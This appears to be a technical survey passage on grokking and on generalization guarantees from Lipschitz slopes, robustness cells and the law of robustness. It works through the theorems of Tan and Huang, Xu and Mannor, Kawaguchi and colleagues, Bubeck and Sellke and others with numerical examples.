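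If the weights shrink and the minimum becomes flatter, g falls and r grows. Tan and Huang conclude that a falling weight norm is sufficient for grokking, though not necessary. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because the norm enters only through its product with the sharpness. A falling norm therefore helps only if the sharpness does not rise enough to cancel it. The radius also can't exceed 1/(2β), even if g reaches zero, so the theorem doesn't cover test points beyond that distance, however small the weights become.

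### Gaps and losses in the proof

The theorem is false as worded because it doesn't require test points to have the same labels as the training points near them. Adding that premise repairs it. Suppose the test set consists of the training inputs with all their labels changed. Every test point is at distance zero from a training point, so the theorem implies 100% test accuracy, but the network gets every test point wrong.

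The assumption about β is harder to repair. Tan and Huang's experiments use ReLU networks, which have no finite β unless they are linear, so the theorem gives them no positive radius. Bounding the slope along the whole segment would work for ReLU, but the argument would then no longer use the sharpness, which depends on gradients at the training points. Ma and Ying's local smoothness condition would keep the link to sharpness, but with an unmeasured constant C.

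The analysis also assumes squared-error loss, whereas Tan and Huang trained their modular-addition network with cross-entropy. With two classes, the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the difference between the scores is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. If the correct class's score is 10 higher, this curvature is about 0.000045, so the sharpness can be about 22,000 times smaller than the mean squared weight gradient, which limits the input slope. Using that gradient directly and replacing the one-hot outputs with margins would give a valid theorem, but it would no longer be about flatness.

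A smaller problem is that most grokking experiments use weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, so training usually settles slightly short of an exact fit to the targets. If every training output is within e of its target, the argument still works with a threshold of 0.707 − e.

Other steps are valid but make the bound looser than necessary. Passing from the average slope to the slope at one point introduces a factor of √n, which is needed only if a single example could account for all the slope. At most 1% of the training points can have a squared slope more than 100 times the average squared slope, so a factor of 10 is enough for the other 99%, whatever n is. Measuring the slope at each training point would avoid the factor.

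The third and fifth steps lose more. Integrating the slope along the segment and using the threshold 1/√2 gives the radius

(√(g² + √2·β) − g)/β,

with no need for a cap at 1. For g = 2 and β = 50, this is 0.133, while Tan and Huang's formula gives 0.0096, about 14 times less.

Even this larger radius would not explain grokking on modular addition with one-hot inputs, where the guaranteed accuracy is zero for every interpolating network.

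### The predicted accuracy curve

Tan and Huang also use the theorem to draw a curve of test accuracy against training steps, and it has the sudden rise characteristic of grokking. Such a curve needs two things that the theorem does not supply, namely how g changes during training and how far test points are from training points. They assume that 2g falls as a − b·log₁₀ t, where t is the number of steps, and that the distances are the absolute values of draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. They chose the constants a = 1925, b = 500, β = ½ and a variance of 1/100 instead of measuring them. The radius at step t is then

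r = 1/(1926 − 500·log₁₀ t),

and the guaranteed accuracy is the probability that a distance is at most r.

| Step | Assumed 2g | Radius r | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 425 | 0.0023 | 1.9% |
| 5,000 | 75.5 | 0.013 | 10.4% |
| 6,000 | 35.9 | 0.027 | 21.3% |
| 7,000 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 99.6% |

The jump comes from taking the reciprocal of a number that the assumed formula brings close to zero. Between steps 6,000 and 7,000, 2g falls by 33, less than a tenth of its fall between steps 1,000 and 5,000, but the radius grows almost elevenfold. The formula reaches 2g = 0 near step 7,080. After that, it gives a negative g, which is impossible because g is a square root.

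Other equally arbitrary assumptions remove the jump. If 2g starts at the same 425 at step 1,000 but falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, the guaranteed accuracy at step 7,000 is 13%. If 2g decays as originally assumed but the distances are ten times larger, the guaranteed accuracy is 23% at step 7,000 and can never exceed 68%, because the radius is at most 1. Half of the assumed distances are below 0.067, whereas Prach and Lampert estimate roughly 9 for CIFAR-10. The curve therefore shows that the theorem is compatible with a sudden rise, but it doesn't predict whether or when a real network will generalize.

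### What Tan and Huang measured

Tan and Huang's experiments do not depend on the theorem. They trained networks on MNIST and on modular addition and measured several quantities during the delay. Sharpness and the error caused by random input perturbations both fell continuously. The weight norm usually began to fall before test accuracy rose, so it was a poor predictor of when the rise would come.

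They therefore proposed two measures based on the network's outputs for noisy inputs. One is an entropy that describes how much these outputs vary across examples, and the other is the mutual information between the noisy inputs and the outputs, computed from how similar the examples are to one another. Both changed sharply when test accuracy rose. This is evidence that a network's response to noise changes when it starts to generalize, but not that the change causes the generalization.

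Their training method is a better test of cause, because it intervenes. They added random noise to the training inputs, with a variance of

σ = max(λ₁·(1 − training accuracy), λ₂)

in each coordinate, where λ₁ and λ₂ are constants. The noise starts out strong and shrinks to λ₂ as the network fits its data. Networks trained in this way generalized sooner on both tasks.

If the network's output is roughly linear over the range of the input noise, the noise adds σ times the sum of the squared entries of the input Jacobian to the expected squared error of each example, so training on noisy inputs penalizes steepness around the training points. But the noise also gives the network new examples and makes memorizing harder, so the experiment doesn't show that the change in slope alone caused the faster generalization. Tan and Huang compare the noise to data augmentation, the common practice of training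 on altered copies of images, and suggest that this practice may explain why grokking is rare in ordinary training.

The result on modular addition suggests an explanation based on commutativity rather than distance. Tan and Huang measured how often a network gave the same answer to a + b and b + a, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Under standard training, networks failed this test until they grokked, but they learned the rule sooner when trained with input noise. Adding the rule to the training loss as an extra term also sped up generalization, though less than the noise did, so Tan and Huang take commutativity as a partial explanation of why the noise helps.

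A network must give swapped pairs the same answer to be perfectly accurate, but this is not sufficient, since a network that always answers 0 would also do this. Still, the finding is hard to express in terms of certified balls, because swapping two different numbers moves the one-hot input by a distance of 2, and many pairs with other answers are closer than that. Noise that helps a network treat (a, b) and (b, a) alike therefore helps it learn a relation between distant inputs.

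### Weight norm and learned structure

The two best-known explanations of grokking concern the size of the weights and the structure that the network learns. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) proposed the weight-norm account. In this account, a network that starts with large weights quickly fits the training data but generalizes badly. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until their norm falls in a range where solutions generalize. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on MNIST, although the effect was relatively weak and needed a slightly non-standard setup.

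Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether a network must reach a particular weight norm to generalize. They trained small networks on modular addition. For the modulus 59, test accuracy reached 90% at a norm between 54.8 and 56.4, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. They then rescaled the weights after every training step to hold the norm at a fixed multiple ρ of this value. The networks generalized at every norm tested, so the value was not a threshold. But the time they took grew roughly as e^(7.5ρ), so holding the norm 10% higher about doubled the delay.

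So at least in these networks, the weight norm controls when grokking happens, but grokking can happen without the norm falling. The norm had less control over the timing when Khanh and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations and so makes the function depend less on the size of the weights. They also cite Golechha's experiments, in which networks trained without weight decay grokked on MNIST and film reviews while their weight norm increased. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which grokking also occurs without weight decay.

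The other account explains what the network learns. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition and found that it represented numbers by sines and cosines at a few frequencies. Each number can be pictured as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past a full turn has the same effect as taking the remainder. Measures of this structure improve gradually during the plateau, before test accuracy rises.

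Unlike the Lipschitz argument in input space, this account explains how a network can answer a pair correctly when all the closest training pairs have different answers. It also makes commutativity unsurprising, because the sum of two angles does not depend on their order.

Researchers still dispute whether changes in weight norm cause changes in a network's internal structure or the reverse. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), Varma and colleagues reverse the weight-norm account by proposing that the network first finds an efficient solution, after which weight decay can reduce the norm without harming accuracy. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also favours structure as the cause. It compared networks matched by weight norm and found that a change in their internal representations, not in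 the norm, immediately preceded generalization.

The two accounts can be combined. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), a structured solution has a lower norm than a memorizing one, and the delay is the time weight decay needs to close the gap in norm. The network does not generalize within a practical training run if weight decay is too weak, and it never fits the training data if weight decay is too strong. Bertolotti and Cazzola conclude from their survey that no single mechanism explains all the findings.

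### Later tests of the robustness account

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reports many cases in which networks became robust to adversarial examples long after they reached high test accuracy. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to classify adversarially perturbed test images correctly only after about 10,000 steps, and its accuracy on them almost matched its ordinary test accuracy after 200,000. Robustness to perturbations of that size at test points can't have produced the high test accuracy that came before it, though a gentler slope in the network's function around the training points might have contributed.

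Humayun and colleagues also estimated how many kinks a network's function has near the data. Late in training, the kinks moved away from the training points and gathered around the decision boundary, making the function smoother near the data and less smooth at the boundary. A global Lipschitz constant could stay high throughout this change, so only local bounds are likely to reflect it.

In the most direct test, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (*GrokAlign*, 2025) trained networks on MNIST from large initial weights and penalized the size of the input Jacobian at the training points. These networks reached 85% test accuracy in 7.56 times fewer steps than the baseline with cross-entropy loss, and 1.69 times fewer with squared-error loss. When the researchers instead kept the Jacobians large, the network did not generalize during the run. This is good evidence that the size of the Jacobian at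 the training points affects grokking on MNIST.

Walker and colleagues also tried a version of Tan and Huang's input noise. It reduced the number of steps by a factor of 1.32 with cross-entropy and 1.23 with squared error, but took 1.92 times as long in both cases because each step was slower. The comparison may understate how well the original method works, because they describe the noise as proportional to training accuracy, while Tan and Huang's formula makes it shrink as training accuracy rises.

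Faster generalization under a Jacobian penalty does not confirm the Lipschitz argument. Walker and colleagues did not compare certified radii with distances to the nearest training example, and they explain the effect differently. They prove that if the Jacobian's size is limited and there is no bias term, training loss is lowest when each row of the Jacobian is a multiple of the input. The network then responds most strongly to changes in the direction of the training image. In their experiments, the penalty increased this alignment, but the input noise barely changed it.

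On modular addition, the penalty did not speed up grokking. It helped only when Walker and colleagues kept training from changing the embeddings, the vectors that represent the numbers inside the network. They suggest that the penalty favours a solution that sorts inputs into classes over one that carries out an algorithm. If so, keeping the slope small can make it harder for the network to learn a useful structure on this task.

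Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, intervened on flatness instead. They used relative flatness, a single-layer measure that is unaffected by the weight rescaling Dinh and colleagues described. Lower values mean a flatter network. On modular arithmetic, the measure stayed high while the network memorized and dropped sharply when generalization began. They then rewarded networks for being sharp, and a network on CIFAR-10 reached only about 60% validation accuracy, compared with about 78% at best. When they removed the reward after 200 passes and added standard regularization, accuracy recovered and the measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9.

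The experiment shows that pushing a network towards sharp solutions can delay generalization, but it does not establish the title's claim that flatness is necessary. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a network that received the reward throughout training still reached about 38%, compared with about 43% at best. Han and colleagues also note that encouraging flatter minima does not substantially improve generalization.

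Their theory requires that labels stay constant in small regions of feature space and that the training features represent those of new data. These assumptions resemble the matching-label and closeness premises. Han and colleagues consider both justified for modular arithmetic, and found that the features became more representative as generalization began. With one-hot inputs, however, the network must first learn features that place pairs with the same answer close together. Flatness in the last layer can help explain why those features generalize, but it doesn't explain how the network learned them.

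## Guarantees that do not need the test points

Computing the guaranteed accuracy requires the test points and their labels, and anyone who has those could run the network on them and count its mistakes. A guarantee for inputs that nobody has collected yet would be more useful. Such a guarantee usually assumes that the training examples and all future examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. One can then bound the expected loss on a new example, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. The loss can be any measure of error between 0 and some maximum M. If it is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, then M = 1 and the expected loss is the error rate.

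### Cells instead of distances

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, adapt the Lipschitz argument to this setting by requiring a point to share a cell with a training example instead of being close to one. They divide the space of all possible labelled examples into K cells before seeing any training data. They call a learning algorithm (K, ε)-robust if the trained network's loss at any training example differs by at most ε from its loss at every other example in the same cell. ε may depend on the training set.

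ε can be computed from a Lipschitz constant, and K from a covering number. The covering number N(γ/2) is the smallest number of balls of radius γ/2 that cover the input space. Assigning each input to the first ball that contains it gives N(γ/2) regions, and two inputs in the same region are at most γ apart. Splitting every region by label then gives K = 10·N(γ/2) cells for ten classes. If the loss changes by at most c per unit of input distance, it varies by at most ε = cγ within a cell. Reducing γ therefore lowers ε but raises K.

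For the error rate, a certified radius makes ε zero. If a network fits the training data exactly and every cell is narrower than the network's certified radius, the network correctly classifies every example that shares a cell with a training example. Examples in the same cell have the same label, because an example with a different label belongs to a different cell. If that cell contains no training example, the statistical part of the bound has to account for the differently labeled example.

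Xu and Mannor prove that for a (K, ε)-robust algorithm and n training examples, the expected loss and the training loss differ by at most

ε + M·√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof compares the share of training examples in each cell, n_i/n, with the cell's true probability p_i. If these were equal, the two losses could differ only because the loss varies within cells, which accounts for ε. Unequal shares add at most M·Σ|n_i/n − p_i|. This sum is twice the largest amount by which the share of training examples in a union of cells exceeds the union's probability. For a single union, the excess reaches λ/2 with probability at most e^(−nλ²/2), by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to be far from its expected value. There are 2^K unions, so the sum reaches λ with probability at most 2^K·e^(−nλ²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and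 solving for λ gives the square root in the theorem.

The counting step uses only the examples and the cells, so it remains valid even though the network was trained to fit those same examples.

### How many cells a dataset can support

With 60,000 training examples, the size of MNIST, and δ = 0.05, the second term is below 0.1·M only if K is at most 428, which allows 42 input regions for ten classes. The bound is uninformative once this term reaches M, which happens when K exceeds 43,276. Halving the ranges of 12 of MNIST's 784 pixels gives 4,096 regions and raises K to 40,960, but reduces the diagonal of each region only from 28 to 27.8.

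The bound can work in low dimensions. Suppose the inputs lie in the unit square, there are two classes, and an interpolating network has a certified radius of 0.3. Squares with sides of 0.2 are narrow enough, so K = 50, and 7,530 examples guarantee an error rate of at most 10%. The same guarantee requires about 60,500 examples in three dimensions and about 7 trillion in ten.

The theorem's bound is loose partly because the theorem is general. An interpolating network whose certified radius exceeds the width of the cells can make mistakes only in cells without training examples. The calculation in Prach and Lampert's proof shows that a new example lands in such a cell with probability at most K/(e·n), averaged over training sets. For 428 cells and 60,000 examples, this bound is 0.26% instead of 10%. It would guarantee an average error of at most 10% with up to about 16,300 cells, but images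 need far more cells than that.

Xu and Mannor bound a neural network's slope by multiplying together a bound for each layer, which gives a loose result. If the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most 2, then ε = 2¹⁰·γ = 1,024γ for a ten-layer ReLU network. Keeping ε below 0.1 then requires dividing every input coordinate into more than 10,000 slices.

The theorem also applies when the loss varies by at most ε around only some of the training examples, but each of the others adds M/n to the bound. If 3% of the examples lie too close to the decision boundary, for instance, the bound on the error rate rises by three percentage points. With a global constant, by contrast, one close pair of differently labelled examples limits every certified radius.

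One can also choose among several sets of cells after training, as long as the set for each K was fixed beforehand. This replaces 1/δ with K(K + 1)/δ, which raises the second term for 428 cells from 0.100·M to only 0.102·M.

Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalization. It requires only that, for nearly all possible test sets, any excess of the average test loss over the training loss shrink to zero as the data grow. This condition is close to the definition of generalization and doesn't involve distance or slope, so the result doesn't imply that accurate networks must have gentle slopes.

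### Counting only the occupied cells

Most cells in a high-dimensional space never contain any data. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, use this to replace the second term with

M·((√2 + 1)·√(T·ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T·ln(2K/δ)/n),

where T is the number of cells that hold at least one training example. M now needs to bound only the trained network's loss, not that of every network training could have produced. The total number of cells matters only through its logarithm. The proof avoids estimating the empty cells one by one, since their total probability is 1 minus that of the occupied cells.

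The improvement is large when K is very large and the data occupy few cells. With 300 occupied cells out of a million, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the old term is 4.8·M and the new one is 0.89·M. But the new formula has larger constants. Data with ten classes occupy at least ten cells, so the new term falls below 0.1·M only if K is at most about 380, and the old term is also below 0.1·M for such K.

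Kawaguchi and colleagues compared T with K on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other image datasets, but did not compute the full bound, which also includes ε. In their main test, they divided each pixel's range into ten intervals, which gives 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes for MNIST, and T was far smaller than K. However, with that many boxes, the logarithm in the new term is about 1,800, so four occupied boxes are enough to push the term above M. The typical MNIST test image differs from its nearest training image by about 0.9 in some pixel, so nearly every image is alone in its box. If all 60,000 training images are, the new term is about 3,700·M, compared with about 10³⁹⁰·M for the old one.

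They also projected the images at random onto three coordinates before dividing the space. The full training sets then occupied fewer than 30 of 100 cells. They conclude that their bound is tighter here too, but this doesn't follow from T being smaller than K. With 30 occupied cells, the new term is 0.16·M and the old one is 0.05·M, and the new term is smaller only if the data occupy at most two cells. Such coarse cells also group very different images together, so the loss probably varies widely within them and ε is probably close to M.

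### Penalizing the slope during training

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, start from the training objective instead of a finished network. They choose the function u that minimizes

training loss + λ·Lip(u),

where Lip(u) is its Lipschitz constant and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They assume that the data lie on a smooth m-dimensional surface and that the loss is convex in the output and does not change too steeply. As the training set grows, the minimizers then converge everywhere on that surface to the function u\* that minimizes the *expected* loss plus the same penalty. Under a stronger convexity condition, the average squared distance between the two functions is, with high probability, at most a constant times (log n/n)^(1/(m+2)).

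Xu and Mannor's bound gives the same exponent. An m-dimensional surface divides into about γ^(−m) cells of width γ, so apart from constants the bound is γ + √(γ^(−m)/n). The two terms are equal when γ = n^(−1/(m+2)), and the bound then shrinks at that rate as n grows. Prach and Lampert estimated an intrinsic dimension of 28 for CIFAR-10, at which halving the bound takes 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as much data. Finlay and colleagues note that a harder proof would improve the exponent to 1/m.

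The number of layers does not appear in the result because the minimum is taken over all functions, not just networks of a particular design. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover networks trained in the usual way, which may not come near that minimum. The limit u\* also differs from the true labelling function. If a function with Lipschitz constant L_g generated the labels, the expected loss of u\* can be as high as λ·L_g, so λ has to shrink as the data grow.

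In their experiments, Finlay and colleagues penalized the gradient of the loss at the training images, which is easier to compute than the Lipschitz constant. The penalty made the network much more robust but not more accurate. On CIFAR-10 test images, it reduced the largest loss gradient from 85 to 4 and the error rate under adversarial changes of length 0.1 from 54% to 12.5%. The error rate on unaltered test images was 4.07% without the penalty and 4.13% with it.

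### Bounds based on local robustness

In Xu and Mannor's theorem, the worst occupied cell determines ε. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) replaces ε with an average of the largest variation in each cell, weighted by the number of training examples there. For a Lipschitz loss, this replaces the global slope with an average of local slopes. One further version uses the average variation within each cell, and another uses the expected loss there.

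The earlier bounds can still be useful when classes overlap, because each of Xu and Mannor's cells contains examples with only one label. Than and colleagues also argue that overlap makes these bounds useless even for the best possible classifier, since neighbouring examples with different labels force ε to be 1, but this happens only if a cell mixes labels. Suppose every input has a 90% chance of being labelled red and a 10% chance of being labelled blue, so the best classifier always predicts red. With one cell for red examples and one for blue, the loss is 0 throughout the red cell and 1 throughout the blue cell. So ε is 0, and the bound is close to the true error of 10% when n is large.

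Than and colleagues divided the ImageNet photographs into 10,000 cells that mixed labels and evaluated 20 pretrained networks. The type of bound used by Kawaguchi and colleagues gave upper limits of 134% to 153% on the error rate, and averaging the largest variations barely lowered them. Using average variations gave limits of 55% to 92%, and using expected losses gave 44% to 63%.

Than and colleagues estimated the losses within cells from 50,000 held-out labelled images, so these last figures are not guarantees from training data. For one ResNet50, the best bound was 54.6%, the sum of an estimated error of 24.6% and a counting term of 30%. The network's error on the held-out images was 23.9%. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to those images without using cells bounds the true error by 24.5% at the same 99% confidence.

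*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports error bounds of 30% to 56% for 30 ImageNet networks and states that they can be computed from training data alone. The theorem behind these figures is false. Its bound is the training error plus a term that depends on how the training images are spread over 200 cells, but not on how the network behaves between those images. For cells with randomly chosen centres, this term is 36.7 percentage points.

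A lookup table can store every training image with its label and assign all other images to one fixed class. It makes no training errors, so the theorem puts its error on new images at no more than 36.7%. With 1,000 classes, its actual error is about 99.9%. The proof wrongly treats the training examples as fresh draws even after conditioning on the network fitted to them. Xu and Mannor's theorem avoids this problem because the table's loss jumps from 0 to 1 inside occupied cells, which makes ε equal to 1.

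### What each guarantee requires

| Guarantee | What one must know | Exact fit | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-by-point argument | A slope bound, and the test points with their labels | Not needed, but margins must be positive | Allowed, but close conflicting labels shrink the radius |
| Xu and Mannor | Cells fixed in advance, and a limit on how much the loss varies in occupied ones | Not needed; training loss adds to the bound | Allowed |
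| Kawaguchi and colleagues | The same, plus the number of occupied cells | Not needed; training loss adds to the bound | Allowed |
| Finlay and colleagues | The dimension of the data and several unspecified constants | Not needed | Not covered; each input has one fixed label |
| Than and colleagues | The loss or its variation in each cell, which they estimate from held-out data | Not needed | Allowed |

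It is hard to get a useful bound for a network that fits noisy labels exactly, even where a theorem permits it. Suppose two classes occupy well-separated regions and a random 5% of labels are wrong. A network that ignores the wrong labels has a training error of about 5% and a constant loss within each cell, so Xu and Mannor's bound is 5% plus the counting term. A network that fits the wrong labels has no training error, but it must change its prediction around each mislabelled example. Its loss then varies by 1 within the surrounding cells unless they are tiny, which makes K very large. On artificial data with 10% wrong labels, Finlay and colleagues show that the penalized function benefits from a looser fit and corrects the errors.

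The statistical guarantees, unlike the point-by-point argument, also require assumptions about how the inputs are generated. They fail if new inputs come from a different source than the training data, for example photographs from another camera. Xu and Mannor extend their guarantee to examples that depend on earlier ones, as in a time series, but only if the process that generates them settles quickly into a stable distribution.

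## What an exact fit with a small slope requires

Whether a network can fit its training data exactly and still have a small slope depends on how far apart the training points are, how many parameters the network has and, above all, whether some labels are wrong.

### Fitting a wrong label

Suppose two photographs of dogs are 0.1 apart and one is mislabelled as a cat. An interpolating network's output must change by √2 between them, so the slope somewhere between the photographs is at least √2/0.1 ≈ 14, and the certified radius is at most 0.05. If the photographs are 0.01 apart, the slope is at least 141 and the radius at most 0.005. A network that does not fit the wrong label can have zero slope between the photographs.

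Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the examples in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled. If such errors are random, they remove nearly all the accuracy that a global Lipschitz constant could guarantee. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, and 1% of new inputs lie within a distance r of one. New inputs and training points come from the same distribution, so about 1% of the training points, or 500, also lie within r of another training point. Conflicting labels among these neighbours are least likely if the 500 points form 250 separate pairs, and even then the chance of no conflict is only about one in 14 million. Two examples with conflicting labels are therefore almost certainly within r of each other. The certified radius is then at most r/2, and fewer than 1% of new inputs are that close to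 a training point.

People mostly mislabel ambiguous examples, so real labelling errors are not random. In the image datasets that Yang and colleagues measured, images with conflicting labels are rarely close together, but only because nearly all the images are far apart, which means that test images are also far from the training images.

### The law of robustness

A network may need a large Lipschitz constant to fit its training data, even if no two training points are close. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that this happens when the data are noisy and the network has too few parameters.

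The theorem concerns functions with one output and a training set of n examples, each with d input coordinates and a target between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the target given the input, and no function can have a lower expected squared error. For example, if the targets are +1 and −1 and a random 5% have the wrong sign, σ² is 4·0.05·0.95 = 0.19. A function fits the data below the noise level if its mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε for some positive ε. For an exact fit, ε = σ².

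The theorem has three conditions:

- The noise level is positive.
- The functions form a family with p parameters of limited size, and a small change in the parameters changes the output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*. For any function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its output differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−d·t²/(2c·L²)), where c is a constant. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this, as do suitably scaled Gaussian data. The theorem also covers mixtures of a limited number of such distributions, although a mixture need not satisfy isoperimetry itself.

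With high probability over the training data, every function in the family that fits below the noise level then has

L ≥ ε·√(nd/p),

apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. With 60,000 examples and 784 coordinates, the size of MNIST, nd is 47 million. The square root is 28 with one parameter per example, 6.9 with a million parameters and 1 with 47 million. A smooth fit can therefore require d times as many parameters as an exact fit alone.

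The idea of the proof is easiest to see for an exact fit to random labels of +1 and −1. The labels are 2 apart, so the mean output of any single function chosen before the data are drawn is at least 1 away from one of them. By isoperimetry, the function outputs that label with probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2c·L²)). About half the examples have that label, so the probability that the function fits every example is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. For N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large. A family with p parameters is infinite, but about e^p functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, are enough to approximate the rest. A fit is therefore likely only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

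Noise is essential because a function can't predict it and can fit it only by memorizing it. Without noise, one smooth function with few parameters might fit any number of examples. For instance, if the true labelling rule is linear, a linear function with d + 1 parameters is enough.

The law describes how the slope scales, but the bound it proves is too small to be useful. The theorem includes a constant of ε/(512·√c) and multiplies the number of parameters by a logarithmic factor. With ε and c equal to 1 and a logarithm of 20, the proved bound for 60,000 parameters is 0.012, compared with 28 without these factors. This is weaker than the lower bound of 1 on the Lipschitz constant of any function that takes the values +1 and −1 on a sphere of radius 1.

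Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which accuracy on adversarially perturbed MNIST images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. If MNIST has an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. They call the comparison highly speculative. It is weak evidence because the prediction depends on an assumed dimension and the experiments measured test accuracy instead of slope.

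### Smooth fits to random labels

On a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, random points are typically about √2 apart, and very likely all at least 1 apart unless n grows exponentially with d. A function can then have a separate bump at each training point, equal to the label at the centre and shrinking linearly to 0 at distance ½. This function fits any labels exactly, has L = 2 and needs only n(d + 1) stored numbers. Bubeck and Sellke use a similar construction to show that their law is nearly the best possible.

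The bump function returns 0 at almost every new input, because new inputs are also at least 1 away from all the training points. For targets of +1 and −1, the certified radius is 1/L, here ½, so the certified balls contain almost no test points. The distances between inputs that allow a smooth fit therefore also prevent the Lipschitz argument from guaranteeing accuracy on almost all test points.

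Isoperimetry has a similar effect on any smooth function. With d = 784, c = 1 and L = 2, the output differs from its mean by ½ or more with probability below one in 10 billion. Such a function can reach +1 and −1 at the training points, but it gives nearly all new inputs almost the same score.

### Other data and other networks

Wu and colleagues drop the isoperimetry assumption and prove a bound of order √(n/p) for any data in a ball of radius 1. Their constant is ε/32, so the bound can exceed 1 only if there are more than 1,000 times as many examples as parameters. The bound is weaker by a factor of √d than the earlier conjecture about two-layer networks that they present it as confirming. That conjecture is stated in terms of the number of hidden units, and a network with m hidden units has about md parameters.

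Their other bound holds for every function that fits the noise, however many parameters it has. It is of order n^(1/d), because n points in a d-dimensional ball cannot all be much farther apart than n^(−1/d). For 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 224 in two dimensions, 3.0 in ten and 1.4 in 30. So in low dimensions, no network can fit noise with a small slope, however large it is. Wu and colleagues conclude that big data hurts robust interpolation. This is compatible with the finding that more training images made networks more robust on CIFAR-10 test images, because the bound applies only to functions that fit the noise.

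*Isoperimetry* also excludes some common distributions whose tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the order √(nd/p) under a weaker, exponential form of concentration, but also requires the complexity of the family to be limited relative to n.

The limit on the size of the parameters is harder to remove. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with very large weights that violate the law. For two-layer networks, *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) proves a bound of order √(n/m), but the bound weakens as the permitted weights grow. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the restriction for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, though its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor.

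The proof uses the fact that each hidden ReLU unit bends the function along a flat surface. At a typical point on that surface no other unit bends the function, so nothing cancels the change in slope. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L at a bend, so each unit's bend is limited to that size, however large the weights are. The proof then counts functions as before. The result applies to data spread evenly over a sphere or drawn from a Gaussian distribution. For smooth activations, the conjecture remains largely open.

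A classifier that outputs only a label has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at the decision boundary. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replace slope with the average distance from an input to that boundary. They assume isoperimetry and a finite family of classifiers, and p now stands for the logarithm of the family's size. If p is at least n, a classifier whose training error is ε below the lowest true error in the family has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd))/ε, ignoring constants and a term that shrinks with d. They conclude that a large average distance requires about nd parameters. Unlike the original law, the theorem applies to networks with coarsely rounded weights or units that switch abruptly.

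For balanced classes, however, the theorem adds little to isoperimetry. The distance to the boundary, counted as negative on one side, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so under isoperimetry it stays close to its mean. If a classifier predicts each of two classes half the time, its average distance to the boundary is below 3.5·√(c/d), however large the classifier is. On such data, only a classifier that predicts the same class almost everywhere can have an average distance near 1. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks had larger average distances, which rose along with test accuracy. These results support a link between average distance and accuracy, but not the theorem's claim about why large networks are needed.

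*Does Order Matter* connects the law to robust generalization, which is whether a network with low loss on perturbed training inputs also has low loss on perturbed test inputs. If a network fits its training data exactly, moving a training input by a distance ρ raises its squared error to at most L²·ρ². The expected error on new inputs is at least σ², so the gap between the two is at least σ² − L²·ρ². With 5% wrong labels, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.19 with no perturbation, so the gap comes from fitting noise and is not specific to robustness. For functions with low robust loss, the paper also derives a bound on L that depends on ρ. Wu and colleagues' bound of order n^(1/d) still applies to these functions.

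### Accurate predictions without a small slope

Accurate networks need not have gentle slopes, so a low guaranteed accuracy does not by itself count against a network. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) shows this with a variant of the nearest-neighbour rule. The score at a new input is a weighted average of the targets of its k nearest training points, where a point at distance t has weight t^(−a) for a fixed positive a. The weight grows without limit as t approaches 0, so the rule fits every training target exactly, including the wrong ones. A little farther from a point with a wrong target, its neighbours with correct targets outweigh it.

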